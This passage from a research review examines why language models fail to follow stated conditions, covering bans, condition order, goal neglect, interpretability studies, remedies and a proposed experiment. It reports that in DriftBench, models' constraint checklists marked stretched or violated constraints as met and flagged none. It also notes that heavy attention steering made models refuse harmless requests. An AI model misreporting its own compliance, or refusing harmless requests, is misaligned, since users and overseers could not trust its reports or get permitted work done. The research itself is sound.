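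The choice of rules probably explains most of the difference in compliance between the prohibitions. At turn 25, Mistral obeyed the ban on "however" every time and the ban on bullet points 20% of the time, although both had been in the same document for equally long. The final request was for a detailed technical summary with a timeline and a list of affected components, which suits bullet points but gives little reason to write "however". Gamage tried to rule out difficulty as the explanation by comparing the bullet ban with the incident number rule, having classed both as hard. But that classification was a judgement made in advance, and copying a fixed string may be easier than giving up a habitual format.

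Gamage ran no conversations without the policy, so we don't know how often these models use bullet points, code blocks or "however" when nothing prohibits them.

### When the forbidden word is the natural answer

A model's habits can make it break a rule that it is otherwise clearly following. In one of Mittal's examples, Llama had to answer a trivia question in capitals, and did so except for one word, which it twice wrote as "Binnacle". Prohibitions are especially vulnerable to this, because people usually forbid things that would otherwise happen.

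*Semantic Gravity Wells* measured the strength of the habit directly, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The study used 2,500 prompts with one natural one-word answer, such as the capital of France. It first measured the probability P₀ that the model would give this answer with no ban in place. It then banned the word and generated 16 answers to each prompt, or 40,000 in all. The chance of a violation followed the curve

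p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 P₀)

where σ again converts the sum into a probability. The curve gives a violation rate of 5% if the model would never have used the word, 17% if it would have used it half the time, and 45% if it would always have used it. Individual prompts varied widely around the curve, so P₀ is a better guide to the average for many prompts than to any single one.

The pull towards a word, measured as P₀, resembles a memory's total activation in ACT-R more than its base-level activation. Total activation includes support from the current cues, which base-level activation leaves out. The study measured P₀ with the question in the prompt, and "the capital of France" is a strong cue for "Paris".

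ACT-R also suggests why a ban could backfire. Banning "Paris" mentions it, and a recent mention raises base-level activation. The base-level equation is logarithmic, so one more mention adds a lot to a weak memory's activation and very little to a strong one's. If the ban also imposes a fixed penalty, it should suppress strongly favoured words and have little effect on unlikely ones. The study's results show this pattern. Averaged over successes and failures, the ban lowered the word's probability by about 0.56 when P₀ was at least 0.8, and hardly changed it when P₀ was below 0.2. The fit is only loose, because a familiar word can still have a low P₀ if it doesn't suit the question.

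Mentioning a word in order to ban it sometimes made the model more likely to use it. This happened in 27% of the prompts where the model's most likely answer broke the ban, compared with 13% of the other prompts. In another 40% of the failures, the ban clearly lowered the word's probability, but not enough.

At the point where the answer begins, the model paid almost the same attention to the forbidden word and to "Do not" in failures as in successes, which suggests that it did not fail by overlooking the ban. The difference arose in the last six of the model's 28 layers. There the feed-forward networks, which process each token separately, raised the forbidden word's score, while attention in the final layers lowered it. For strongly favoured words, the increase in the last layer was larger in failures (12.4 against 9.7, in the units of the model's raw scores) and the decrease was smaller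 (0.8 against 1.2).

To check that these layers mattered, the study replaced the model's internal state in one late layer with the state from a run without the ban. When the model had obeyed the ban, this raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38 on average. When it had broken the ban, the replacement lowered the probability by up to 0.15, so the ban had apparently made the word more likely. These results support the explanation that the model breaks the ban because of a competing habit rather than a failure to find the rule, but they cover only one-word answers from one small model.

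Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, studied longer texts. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people struggled not to think of a white bear after being told not to. Ramnauth and Scassellati asked Llama 3.1 8B to describe a scene, with an instruction to include a concept, an instruction to avoid it, or no instruction about it. They then trained probes to detect the concept in the model's internal activations. Overall, the concept was easiest to detect when the model had to include it, somewhat harder when the model had to avoid it, and much harder when the prompt didn't involve it. Banning a concept therefore keeps it active, but no more active than an ordinary mention does, whereas the strongest form of the white bear effect would make it more active.

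Average attention to the forbidden concept was slightly lower under a ban than under a request to include it, although some individual heads showed the opposite. The banned concept never appeared by name in the replies, but this is weak evidence that bans work, because Ramnauth and Scassellati say they excluded replies that broke the ban from their analyses. The model also had little tendency to name the concept, doing so in only 10% of its descriptions when the prompt didn't mention it. Even so, the texts written under a ban were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than those written without one.

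In Vasileva's tests of letter bans, where the banned letter appeared in the content itself, 71% of the violations fell in the first fifth of the text. This is some evidence against the idea that the model starts out following the rule and gradually stops, since violations would then come late. It doesn't show whether the cause is habit or neglect, because a common letter would also turn up early if the model ignored the ban completely.

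### The order of the conditions

A condition's place in the prompt could matter as well as its type. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, gave six models, most of them small, the same sets of seven conditions in different orders. They ranked the conditions by how often models failed them, and described each order with an index:

index = (pairs in hardest-first order − pairs in easiest-first order) / all pairs

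Seven conditions form 21 pairs. The index is 1 when the conditions are ordered from hardest to easiest, −1 when the order is reversed, and 0.90 when two neighbours in the hardest-first order are swapped.

Most of the models did better with the hardest conditions first. Zeng and colleagues also gave the conditions one per turn and scored only the final reply. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B met each of five of the eight types of condition, and how often it met all conditions together. The first three types were hard for the models and the next two were easy.

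| Type of condition | One prompt, easiest first | One prompt, hardest first | One per turn, easiest first | One per turn, hardest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 28% | 30% | 63% | 44% |
| Language of the reply | 28% | 67% | 64% | 71% |
| No commas | 23% | 53% | 54% | 70% |
| Set ending or quotation marks | 63% | 57% | 11% | 73% |
| Required content, such as a postscript | 81% | 75% | 17% | 87% |
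| All conditions | 53% | 61% | 44% | 71% |

Within a single prompt, conditions seem to benefit from appearing early. The language rule and the comma ban gained 39 and 30 points when they moved towards the front, while the easy conditions lost 6 or 7 points when they moved towards the back. Hardest-first may be the better order because hard conditions have more to gain from an early position. But the same types always moved in the same direction, so the experiment can't show whether appearing early helps every condition. The length condition hardly gained, which fits the idea that it is difficult to carry out, since making a word limit more prominent doesn't make counting easier.

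Llama 3 8B broke the comma ban in about half of its replies, even with the instructions in the best order, so Mittal's finding that prohibitions were almost unaffected may not hold for all of them.

Vasileva shuffled the conditions in every prompt and found almost no relation between a condition's position and its success, with an average absolute correlation of 0.029. This measure would miss a pattern in which both the first and the last condition do well. Vasileva's models were also newer and mostly much larger than those Zeng and colleagues tested. The two studies may not conflict, because when Zeng and colleagues put the conditions in a mixed order and estimated how strongly each one influenced the reply, position made little difference.

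When the conditions came one per turn, the model often followed the most recent ones best. Llama 3 8B included the required content in 87% of replies when that condition came near the end of the conversation, but in only 17% when it came near the start. The length condition was also met more often when it came late. These conditions require the model to do something, and compliance faded over a few turns, whereas compliance with the required acts in Gamage's study mostly persisted for 25. One difference is that Gamage's policy applied to every reply, while Zeng and colleagues had the model revise a single text. A small model may treat each new message as a fresh request and drop the earlier conditions.

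The following table brings this evidence together by kind of condition. The last column gives the explanation that fits best so far.

| Kind of condition | Evidence | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Act due at the end of the reply | Fell by 17 to 50 points with an extra task (Mittal); Qwen 3.5 mostly left out the end marker (Gamage); postscripts often held (Mittal) | Unclear scope in many of Mittal's cases; retrieval competition is possible in Qwen |
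| Fixed text elsewhere in every reply | Stayed at 100% or rose towards it over 25 turns (Gamage) | Earlier replies serve as examples |
| Ban on something the model rarely writes | "However" stayed out of at least 90% of replies (Gamage); 5% violations when the pull was weak (*Semantic Gravity Wells*) | Little habit to override |
| Ban on something the model tends to write | Compliance with the bullet ban fell from 73% to 20% in Mistral (Gamage); 44% violations when the pull was strong (*Semantic Gravity Wells*) | Competing habit, which earlier violations may reinforce |
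| Length of the reply | 28% to 30% in a single prompt, whatever the order (Zeng and colleagues) | Execution difficulty |
| All capitals | Fell by 17 to 22 points with an extra task (Mittal) | Unclear scope, or competing habit for particular words |
| Required content from early in a conversation | 17%, against 87% when the condition came late (Zeng and colleagues) | Later requests displace it, through retrieval competition or because the model takes them as replacements |

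## Remembering a condition without acting on it

In the retrieval competition account, a model drops a condition because it fails to retrieve that condition when it applies. The most serious objection is that models can often recite the condition they are breaking. If the model can name the closing date when the bank employee asks, it seems odd to say it had trouble retrieving the rule.

### Models that restate a brief and depart from it

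Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, tested this with a benchmark called DriftBench. Each of its 38 research briefs has five to eight hard constraints, such as a spending cap or a minimum sample size, and three to five banned moves. Seven models wrote proposals in four settings, and the analysis covers 2,116 runs. In one setting, the model wrote a single proposal. In the neutral setting, it wrote one at each of six turns, and the user mostly just said "Continue." In the pressure setting, the user kept asking for more, such as a more novel design or another component. The last setting added reminders that made the model review the brief after turns 2 and 4. In every setting, standing instructions told the model to refuse any change that violated a hard constraint.

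After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model to repeat the constraints and banned moves word for word. The original conversation continued without this request, so the restatement couldn't influence the next proposal. A run counts as "knows but violates" if the last restatement was at least 80% correct but a judge (another language model) gave the final proposal less than full marks for respecting the hard constraints. All restatements that weren't cut short by a length limit were at least 80% correct.

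The table shows how often this happened in six of the models. In the first three columns, Claude Opus 4.6 judged every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which GPT-5.4 judged. In the last column, the judges are swapped.

| Model | Neutral | Pressure | Pressure with reminders | Pressure, other judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 7.9% | 4.1% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.6% | 15.8% | 8.0% | 68.4% |
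| Qwen3-235B | 24.0% | 55.4% | 36.0% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 27.6% | 76.3% | 72.4% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.6% | 93.4% | 92.1% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.7% | 98.7% | 86.8% | 75.0% |

(For the seventh model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the length limit cut off most restatements. With complete restatements, its rate under pressure was 25% with or without reminders, and 80% under the other judge.)

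The levels depend heavily on the judge, but both judges found about the same decline from a single proposal to the pressure setting. "Violates" is also a strong word for most of these runs. In 91% of the runs that Opus 4.6 marked down under pressure, it found a constraint stretched or handled ambiguously, but none clearly violated. When it checked the constraints one by one, it found that models failed to satisfy between 2.6% and 15.2% of them under pressure. Human raters were stricter, finding at least one outright violation in 2 of 26 single proposals and 15 of 41 proposals written under pressure.

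Ordinary forgetting can't explain the decline, because the brief was still in the prompt and the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the model's context. The timing doesn't suggest gradual loss either, because in a turn-by-turn check, Flash-Lite's rate rose from 42% to 79% at the second turn, the first with any pressure, and then only to 87% by the fifth. The models may have prioritized the latest request over the brief. But GPT-5.4 received the same requests and its rate never rose above 21%, so the requests alone don't determine the outcome.

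### What a correct restatement proves

A correct restatement doesn't prove that the model retrieved the constraint while writing, because the question itself is a cue. In the test, Kruthof explicitly asked for the full list of constraints, but nothing cued the rule about sample size when a model was describing its sample.

People also recall more with a cue than without one, as Tulving and Pearlstone's volunteers did when given category names. If someone recalls "sparrow" only after hearing "bird", we don't conclude that they had the word in mind earlier and chose not to write it. Prospective memory fails in a similar way when someone forgets to give a colleague a message but remembers it as soon as the colleague asks. A model has an even easier task because it can copy the brief from its prompt, which is closer to reading aloud from notes than to recall.

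One of Kruthof's examples fits retrieval competition surprisingly well. A brief about measles excluded counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. Flash-Lite wrote 1,000 in its first proposal, before the user had applied any pressure, and repeated that number in every later checklist. When asked to restate the limit, it said 1,000 after the second and fourth turns but 10,000 after the fifth, so the run counts as "knows but violates". The conversation by then contained both the brief's number and the model's own, and the same question sometimes retrieved one and sometimes the other. One run is weak evidence, but "knows" overstates how reliably Flash-Lite recalled the limit in this one.

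The reminders are better evidence against a pure retrieval account. If the models lacked only a cue, supplying one should have helped, and for some it did. Qwen's rate fell by 19 percentage points. Sonnet's fell from 26 of 26 runs to 11 of 20, counting only final proposals that the output limit did not cut short. Llama and Flash-Lite hardly changed. In another test of four models, GPT-5.4-mini checked each proposal and named any constraint it classified as clearly violated before the next turn. Only Flash-Lite clearly improved, from 76% to 50%. Llama's rate was 89% with the warnings and 93% without them.

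A missing cue does not easily explain a failure that comes right after a warning about the same constraint. But the warning came before the model started the next proposal, not at the sentence where the constraint applied. The test also had only one run per brief, so it could have missed a moderate improvement.

### Goal neglect

People can also state a rule and yet make no attempt to follow it. In 1996 the psychologist John Duncan and his co-workers named this failure "goal neglect", and *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample* repeats their definition. Duncan's group designed a test for patients with frontal lobe damage, but found the same failure in the general population.

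In this test, pairs of letters and digits appear on a screen in quick succession. Under the typical instructions given in *Binet's Error*, participants report letters from the right side only, ignore the digits, and switch sides when one of two cues appears. Strict checks confirm that participants understand and remember the rules. A participant who neglects the switching rule keeps reading from the same side after the cue, even though they could say what the cue means.

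Goal neglect becomes more common as instructions get more complex. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* (Duncan, Schramm and colleagues, 2012) summarises a 2008 study in which neglect depended on the total complexity of the instructions, not on how much people had to do at any one moment. A later experiment, in *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, separated the two by having volunteers learn either two or four rules, with only one applying at a time. They missed more targets when they had learned four. *Spatio-Temporal Brain Dynamic Differences in Fluid Intelligence* used the same design and checked that volunteers knew the rules at the start and end of each run.

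Goal neglect differs from the fan effect because the extra rules don't need to share a cue with the rule that applies. Suppose the bank employee adds fifteen rules about the subject line and the opening paragraph. The fan of "last line" stays the same, so the fan effect gives no reason to expect the closing date to be left out more often, but goal neglect does. Kutomanov's word replacements may be a parallel in language models, because GPT-4o mini got worse as the list grew even though each word belonged to only one rule.

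In Duncan's explanation of goal neglect, as *Inattention and task switching performance* describes it, people perform a complex task by building a "task model" from the relevant facts and instructions. Each part of the model has to come into play when its trigger appears. As the instructions grow, the parts compete for limited capacity, and a part can then be too weak to control behaviour even though the person could still put it into words. The stimuli may also matter. *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour* examines how a display that fits two rules can trigger the wrong one.

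People who can repeat a rule sometimes fail to act on it, possibly because it competes with other rules for control of their behavior. The same could be true of a language model. If so, the model's ability to restate a condition would be a much weaker objection to the idea that competition causes dropped conditions. The retrieval account would also change, because rules would compete to influence the output as well as to be recalled.

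The comparison has limits. The volunteers had to keep new rules in mind while reacting to rapid displays, whereas a model has the rules in its prompt and no time limit. Goal neglect also means making no attempt to follow a rule, but in most of the DriftBench lapses, a model stretched a constraint. In the experiments with two or four rules, volunteers could have missed targets through hesitation as well as neglect. How prone people are to goal neglect is more closely related to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, than their scores on ordinary memory-span tests are. No one has shown that language models have a comparable trait.

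### Looking for the condition inside the model

Researchers can examine a model's internal activations while it answers, instead of asking it about a condition. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) did this in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, using questions that have an unstated requirement. For example, a user who wants to wash a car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash that is very near. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there too.

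*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on a benchmark of these questions. A slight hint, such as emphasis on "my car", raised the share of questions that models got right in all ten attempts from 59% to 75%. The models evidently had the necessary knowledge but often didn't use it without a cue. Twelve of the 14 models did worse when a small change to the question removed the requirement, for instance by making the errand a trip to collect a car-wash gift card. Some of their correct answers may therefore reflect a general preference for the more cautious option.

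Li, Krishnan and Padman used two methods on two open models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. The first was a probe like the one Yuksekgonul and colleagues applied to attention weights. It used the model's internal state at the last token of the question to predict whether the requirement applied. On scenarios outside its training data, it was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen and 88.0% for GPT-OSS. The models themselves answered only about 76% of the original questions correctly.

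A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have relied on something other than the requirement, because removing the requirement changes the wording of the question. The strength of the probe's signal correlated only weakly with how strongly the models favoured the right answer (rank correlations were 0.13 for Qwen and 0.22 for GPT-OSS).

The second method, activation patching, changes the model's internal state. The researchers gave the model a version of the question that stated the requirement outright, and saved its internal state at the last token in one layer. They then gave it the original question and replaced its state at the last token in that layer with the saved one. If the saved state carries what was missing, the model should now favour the right answer more strongly.

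In Qwen, the transplant raised the difference in log-probability between the right answer and the tempting one from 1.4 to 7.8, which multiplies the odds of the right answer by nearly 600. In GPT-OSS, the difference changed by only −0.07. The transplant probably didn't just copy the answer "drive" into Qwen, because a copied answer should also have had a large effect in questions without the requirement, and there the difference shifted by only −0.84.

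Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that GPT-OSS represents the requirement but doesn't use it in its decision. The failed transplant only weakly supports this, because they replaced just one state in one layer and acknowledge that a broader intervention might have worked. *Semantic Gravity Wells* shows that such a result can be misleading. Replacing the state at the answer position in any of the first 18 layers had practically no effect on whether Qwen2.5-7B obeyed a ban, but the ban still worked because later layers could read it from other positions.

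GPT-OSS could also use the requirement when it was in the question. Its accuracy rose from 77% to 94% with a sentence stating the requirement, but fell to 69% with a neutral sentence of similar length. The closing date in the bank email is a stated condition, so an explanation of why models overlook unstated conditions may not apply to it.

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) applied patching to stated conditions, using cases in which a model complied only with its reasoning mode on or only with it off. The study recorded the output of one component in one layer while the model processed the prompt in the successful mode, copied it into the failing run, and had the model write the whole reply again. At least one such patch restored compliance in 52% of the failures in a group of conditions labelled "Precision" and 31% of those labelled "Planning". Trying many components increases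 the chance of a lucky success, but luck can't explain most of the "Precision" results, because in the cases where any patch worked, 78% of them did on average. Some failures with stated conditions therefore seem to depend on how the model processes the prompt before it starts replying.

### More attention to conditions, worse answers

Making a model attend more to a condition it has available but doesn't act on may not always help. In factual queries, more attention to a condition went with success. But *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that more attention went with failure to solve the underlying task.

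They started with maths problems, questions that require several facts, and coding tasks that a model had already solved. From each successful answer they derived five conditions that the answer already met, concerning its method, length, style, keywords and structure. The model had therefore shown that it could solve the task while meeting all five. When they added these conditions to the prompt, even Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most robust of the 21 models, solved only 91% of the tasks again, averaged over the three areas. GLM-Z1-32B solved 38% of its coding tasks again.

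A longer prompt accounts for only part of the loss. When Qi and colleagues padded maths problems to match the length of versions with added conditions, six models solved 93% to 98% of the padded problems, compared with 87% to 91% of those with conditions. In another test, the models had to include between 1 and 16 keywords in their answers. On average they met over 94% of these conditions but solved only 84% of the problems.

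Qi and colleagues took the smallest set of tokens that together received half of an attention head's attention, then divided the conditions' share of that set by their share of the whole context. In seven models working on maths problems, this ratio was higher in failed solutions than in successful ones for most of the solution, and the gap widened towards the end.

This fits the idea that attention is limited, so more attention to the conditions leaves less for the problem. But the finding is only a correlation, and the cause could run the other way, since a model that has gone wrong in a calculation might fall back on the conditions near the end. The models also failed at solving the problem rather than at meeting a condition, so the failures don't show that extra attention to the closing date would make a model leave it out. They do show that a model can meet the conditions while failing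 at the task, which a score for compliance alone wouldn't reveal.

### Why the reply doesn't mention the problem

None of this explains why models don't tell the user. One possible reason is that a model that never checks its reply has nothing to report. *ConInstruct*, by He and colleagues, provides some evidence for this from prompts that contain contradictions. When asked directly whether an instruction contained conflicting conditions, DeepSeek-R1 did best, scoring 91.5% on a measure that counts both missed conflicts and false alarms. When asked to carry out such instructions, it answered without mentioning the conflicts at least 96% of the time. Qwen2.5-32B did so in at least 99.5% of cases, although it detected nearly every instruction with more than two conflicts when asked directly.

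The direct question again supplies a cue that is missing while the model writes, so a model that doesn't mention a conflict may not have noticed it. Some models mentioned the problem more often when there were more conflicts, as one would expect if they sometimes fail to notice. Claude 4.5 Sonnet ignored the problem in 53% of replies when there were one or two conflicts, but in only 16% when there were five or six.

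When a prompt told GPT-4o to look for conflicts and ask about them, it requested clarification for 96% of instructions with one conflict, up from 1%, but also for 40% of instructions with no conflict. Telling the user about every suspected problem can therefore lead to unnecessary questions, and a model that developers train to give complete, useful answers may have learned to avoid doing so. He et al. didn't test that explanation.

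DriftBench shows that a model can also check its work without reporting any problems. The instructions required every answer to end with a checklist of constraints. In the final proposals of the five commercial models, the checklists included 229 constraints that the judge considered stretched or violated. The models marked 223 of these as met, sometimes with a hedge, gave no verdict on the other six, and flagged none as broken. They also flagged none of the 4,052 satisfied constraints on their checklists, so the checklists didn't show which constraints the proposals had met. If the employee had asked the model to end with a list confirming all five conditions, it could well have marked the closing date as done.

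## Remedies and experiments that separate the explanations

If the five explanations describe different faults, different remedies should fix them. The bank employee could add a reminder about the closing date, ask the model to plan the email first, have it check its draft, or keep the best of several attempts. Someone with access to the model's internals could raise its attention to the rules. The table shows roughly how much four of these remedies should help under each explanation.

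| Explanation | Reminder | Plan before writing | Best of five tries | More attention to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval competition | Clear gain | Gain if the plan repeats the rules | Some gain | Clear gain |
| Independent accumulation | Little | Little | Large gain | Little |
| Execution difficulty | Little | Some gain | Some gain | Little |
| Competing habit | Small gain | Little | Little if the habit is strong | Some gain |
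| Recall without action | Little | Little | Little | Gain only if the rule acts through attention |

### Reminders

When Mittal added other tasks to a prompt, models followed its formatting rule 67% to 88% of the time. A reminder raised this to 90% to 100%, above the 86% to 89% measured with no extra task. The reminder must therefore have done more than undo the harm from the extra task.

It also changed several things at once. It gave the rule a standard wording, moved it to the top of the prompt under a label marking it as important, and added a closing sentence telling the model to follow all the formatting instructions. These prompts also left out the original writing task, so replies with one maths problem averaged 317 tokens instead of 624. The model had about half as much text in which to break the rule, and no second task to make it unclear what the rule covered.

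In the tests with one to five rules, Mittal added and removed only the closing sentence. The joint rate was higher with it by 5.8 percentage points in o4-mini, 2.5 in Llama and 1.7 in DeepSeek. Each average compares about 120 prompts with the sentence and 120 without, so chance could easily produce differences of this size. In single combinations of rules and maths problems, with ten prompts each, the difference ranged from a 30-point gain to a 30-point loss. One generic sentence doesn't seem to help much when there are several rules, though this test didn't include the required final phrase or JSON, two of the rules for which compliance had fallen most.

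Long conversations provide better evidence that repetition helps. Kutomanov describes MMMT-IF, a 2024 benchmark in which up to six formatting requirements accumulate over up to 20 turns. Repeating all of them at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points on average. The task stayed the same, so the models evidently could meet many of the requirements they had been missing. This fits retrieval competition, but repetition also makes it clear that old rules still apply, which would help a model that processes each message as a new request.

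### Plans, corrections and retries

Vasileva tried three remedies, each on three models. The first was a prompt telling the model to plan before writing. The control prompt allowed equally long output without asking for a plan. Planning did not help. The fitted curves give a per-condition rate of 64% at eight conditions for both prompts, and GPT-5.5's joint rate fell below half at seven conditions with a plan and at eight without one. The models had not simply ignored the request, since Claude 4.7 Opus and GPT-5.5 always wrote the plan and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so 56% of the time. A larger output limit did help, moving DeepSeek's halfway point from three conditions to five without a plan.

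Self-correction, in which the model received its own reply and revised it, raised the joint rate by 11.5 points in DeepSeek, 3.7 in GPT-5.5 and not at all in Claude. Some of DeepSeek's gain may come from a second chance to finish, given how much the output limit mattered. Overall, Vasileva reports that self-correction and retries each let models handle one or two more conditions before the joint rate fell below half.

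The retries are the most informative of the three. If a model meets all the conditions with probability p and every attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)⁵

For p = 30%, this is 83%, a gain of 53 points. The largest gains Vasileva observed were 22 to 24 points, about two-fifths of the largest gain expected if the replies were independent. The five replies almost always differed in wording, but the model tended to fail the same prompts each time.

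This is awkward for any account in which conditions drop out through random lapses. It counts against the simplest form of independent accumulation, and also against an ACT-R model in which fresh noise decides each retrieval. A stable cause fits better, such as a condition that is hard to carry out, a strong habit, or a rival rule that wins every time. (Retries are also less practical than they sound, since somebody has to check which of the five replies passed.)

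Reasoning before answering can also reduce compliance. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models to think step by step, and compliance with simple conditions fell in 13 of 14 models. Llama 3 8B dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%. Reasoning helped with formats and unusual letter or word requirements, but models also focused on content and neglected word limits, or added explanations that broke a rule. They paid less attention to the words of the conditions while writing the answer. Having the model reflect on its answer afterwards usually recovered some of the loss on prompts with one to three simple conditions, but more often reduced compliance on prompts with complex conditions that depended on each other.

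### Why a reminder helps where a plan doesn't

Part of the difference probably comes from the kinds of condition tested. Mittal's main test used one rule at a time, often one that a model can satisfy as long as it doesn't overlook it, such as including a title or a pair of quotation marks. Many of Vasileva's conditions require counting or constant tracking. Even if a plan lists a requirement for seven sentences of matching length, the model still has to write sentences that meet it.

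A plan also puts more text between the rules and the reply, while a reminder at the end of the prompt comes just before the reply starts. Neither is close to the point of use when the rule is to put a date on the last line of an email, because the model writes the rest of the email first.

Much of the contrast may come from differences between the experiments. Mittal's large gains came from prompts that dropped a whole task, while Vasileva compared plans with a closely matched control. With a matched control and several rules, Mittal's reminder helped little more than Vasileva's plan. Nobody seems to have tested a plan on Mittal's single rules or a reminder on Vasileva's counts, which would easily settle how much the kind of condition matters.

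### Steering attention

Yuksekgonul and colleagues left open whether raising attention to a condition makes a model meet it. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, ran nearly that test, using instructions rather than factual queries. Their method, SpotLight, measures how much of each head's attention goes to the instructions. If the share is below a target, SpotLight multiplies the attention weights on the instruction tokens by the target divided by the actual share, then rescales all the weights to sum to one. With a target of 10%, instructions that had 2% of the attention end up with about 9.3%.

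Compliance improved in all seven models. With ten instructions in a prompt, Llama 3.1 70B's per-condition rate rose from 63% to 72% and its joint rate from 20% to 28%. In five-turn conversations, steering cut the average loss of accuracy between the first and last turns from 18.2% to 9.3%.

So too little attention to the instructions causes some failures. But SpotLight multiplies the strength of every instruction token by the same factor, so the instructions' relative shares stay the same. It can reduce competition between the rules as a group and the rest of the context, but not competition between individual rules, such as the closing date and the ban on superlatives. The gains also depended little on the number of instructions. Averaged over the seven models, the per-condition rate rose by 9 points with ten instructions and by 7 points with one to three.

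Steering helped most with conditions on formats, templates and punctuation, and did not help with instructions to be helpful or supportive. Too much steering made the text incoherent, and in tests of refusals it made models refuse harmless requests. *Instruction Following by Principled Attention Boosting of Large Language Models* gives a theoretical version of this account, in which rules from the instructions compete with rules the model picks up from the rest of the context. Its proof concerns this competition between instructions and context, in which boosting attention to the instructions makes them harder to override.

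*Attend to the Active* (Lv, Qin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing competition among rules. It studies prompts with several sub-tasks of which only one should guide the output at a time, such as steps in a chain or branches of a choice. Its method identifies the active sub-task from the attention it attracts and suppresses attention to the others. This improved compliance by 6 to 10 points, according to Vasileva's summary, so inactive instructions can interfere with active ones. In the bank email, the greeting rule is inactive by the last line, and suppressing attention to it might help. The word limit and the ban on superlatives still apply there, so the method cannot reduce competition from them.

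Another kind of steering could help tell a weak rule from an absent one. *DIAL* (2026) starts from the model's next-word probabilities with and without an instruction, and exaggerates the difference:

P(word) ∝ P_without(word)^(1−α) × P_with(word)^α

Here ∝ means "proportional to", and any α above 1 strengthens the instruction. Suppose a model would say "Paris" with probability 90% without a ban and 60% with one, and would otherwise give an acceptable answer. With α = 2, the probability of "Paris" falls to 20%. The ban was too weak on its own, and amplifying it fixes the problem. If the two probabilities had been equal, amplification would have changed nothing, because the instruction had no influence at that point. If the ban had made "Paris" more likely, as sometimes happened in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, amplification would make it more likely still.

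*DIAL* uses these exaggerated probabilities to train a small add-on that adjusts the model's internal state, and reports better compliance with checkable instructions when the instruction is also in the prompt. The method is meant to control how strictly a model follows an instruction, not for diagnosis, but comparing the two probabilities at the start of the last line would show directly whether the closing-date rule had any influence there.

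### Splitting the task and checking each condition

Splitting a task should reduce competition, since the model handles fewer conditions at once. Applying extracted conditions one after another raised accuracy in Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's ranking tasks. Splitting works less well for conditions on the whole result. *Decompose, Plan in Parallel, and Merge* (2025) gives separate parts of a plan to separate agents and then combines them. An agent can still break a condition on its own part, such as the type of transport, and parts that are each acceptable can together exceed the total budget. The system checks the conditions at both stages and sends failures back for another attempt.

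A program can also check each condition separately. *ContextCov* (2026) turns every rule in a coding agent's instruction file into a separate check written in code. Some checks examine a command before the agent can run it, and others search the source code and report the line that breaks the rule. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) warns that checking conditions in isolation loses their context and produces false alarms and missed violations. If an email needs three bullet points only when it mentions fees, a check that only counts bullets will sometimes be wrong. The paper's system records which conditions depend on which before it decides whether the reply complies.

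External checks work whatever caused the failure, so their success does little to separate the explanations. The model's response to a specific complaint is better evidence. If the checker reports that the closing date is missing and the next draft includes it, the model could meet the condition but needed a cue. Another near miss suggests that the model has trouble carrying out the instruction, and a return to the usual polite ending suggests habit. DriftBench's warnings named the violated constraints, but only one of four models clearly improved.

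### A proposed experiment

None of these remedies separates the total number of conditions from the number that apply at the same point. The following proposed experiment, which has not been run, would separate them.

The model writes a customer letter with eight headed sections. Each rule requires one short fact in a named section and has a label, such as "Deadline" for the closing date or "Phone" for the branch number. One rule about the last section is the target, and the experimenter varies three things:

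- The prompt contains four rules or eight. Background sentences that require nothing keep the length the same.
- The target is the only rule about the last section, or one of four. All other rules have a section each.
- Just before the last section, a program pauses the model and inserts a note. The cue reads "The Deadline rule applies here", and the neutral version reads "The last section starts here". Neither gives the date.

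The neutral note is necessary because added text can help even when it doesn't mention a rule. *Exploring Working Memory Capacity in LLMs* (Hong, Cho and Kim, 2025) found that simple marker tokens made the input easier for models to process.

To hold difficulty constant, the experimenter first tests every rule alone in the same letter, keeps those the model follows about 95% of the time, and uses each one as the target equally often in all eight combinations. Fitting four facts into one section may still be harder than fitting one. To check this, a control group would get the full text of all the last section's rules again at the pause. If the model then includes the target as often as it did when the target was alone, the section has enough room for all four.

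A program scores the target as met, nearly met or omitted. Nearly met means the right date is in the wrong section, or a wrong date is in the right one. At the pause, the experimenter also copies the conversation and asks the model in the copy which rules apply to the last section, as in Kruthof's tests.

Detecting a difference between 80% and 70% compliance with 80% power, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, takes about 290 independent prompts per combination, or 2,320 in all. If the analysis pools prompts with four and eight rules, that is also about enough to detect a 10-point difference between how much the cue helps shared targets and how much it helps unshared ones. Five replies to the same prompt don't count as five independent prompts. Kutomanov cites work showing that treating related questions as independent can make standard errors up to three times too small.

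The table gives the predictions for the target rule. The joint rate should fall with eight rules under every explanation, so measuring it wouldn't help separate them.

| Explanation | Eight rules, not four | Shared last section | Cue | Usual failure | Restated in the copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval competition | Small drop | Large drop | Helps mostly when the section is shared | Omission, or a detail from another rule | Less often when the section is shared |
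| Independent accumulation | No change | No change | No change | Mixed | Equally often throughout |
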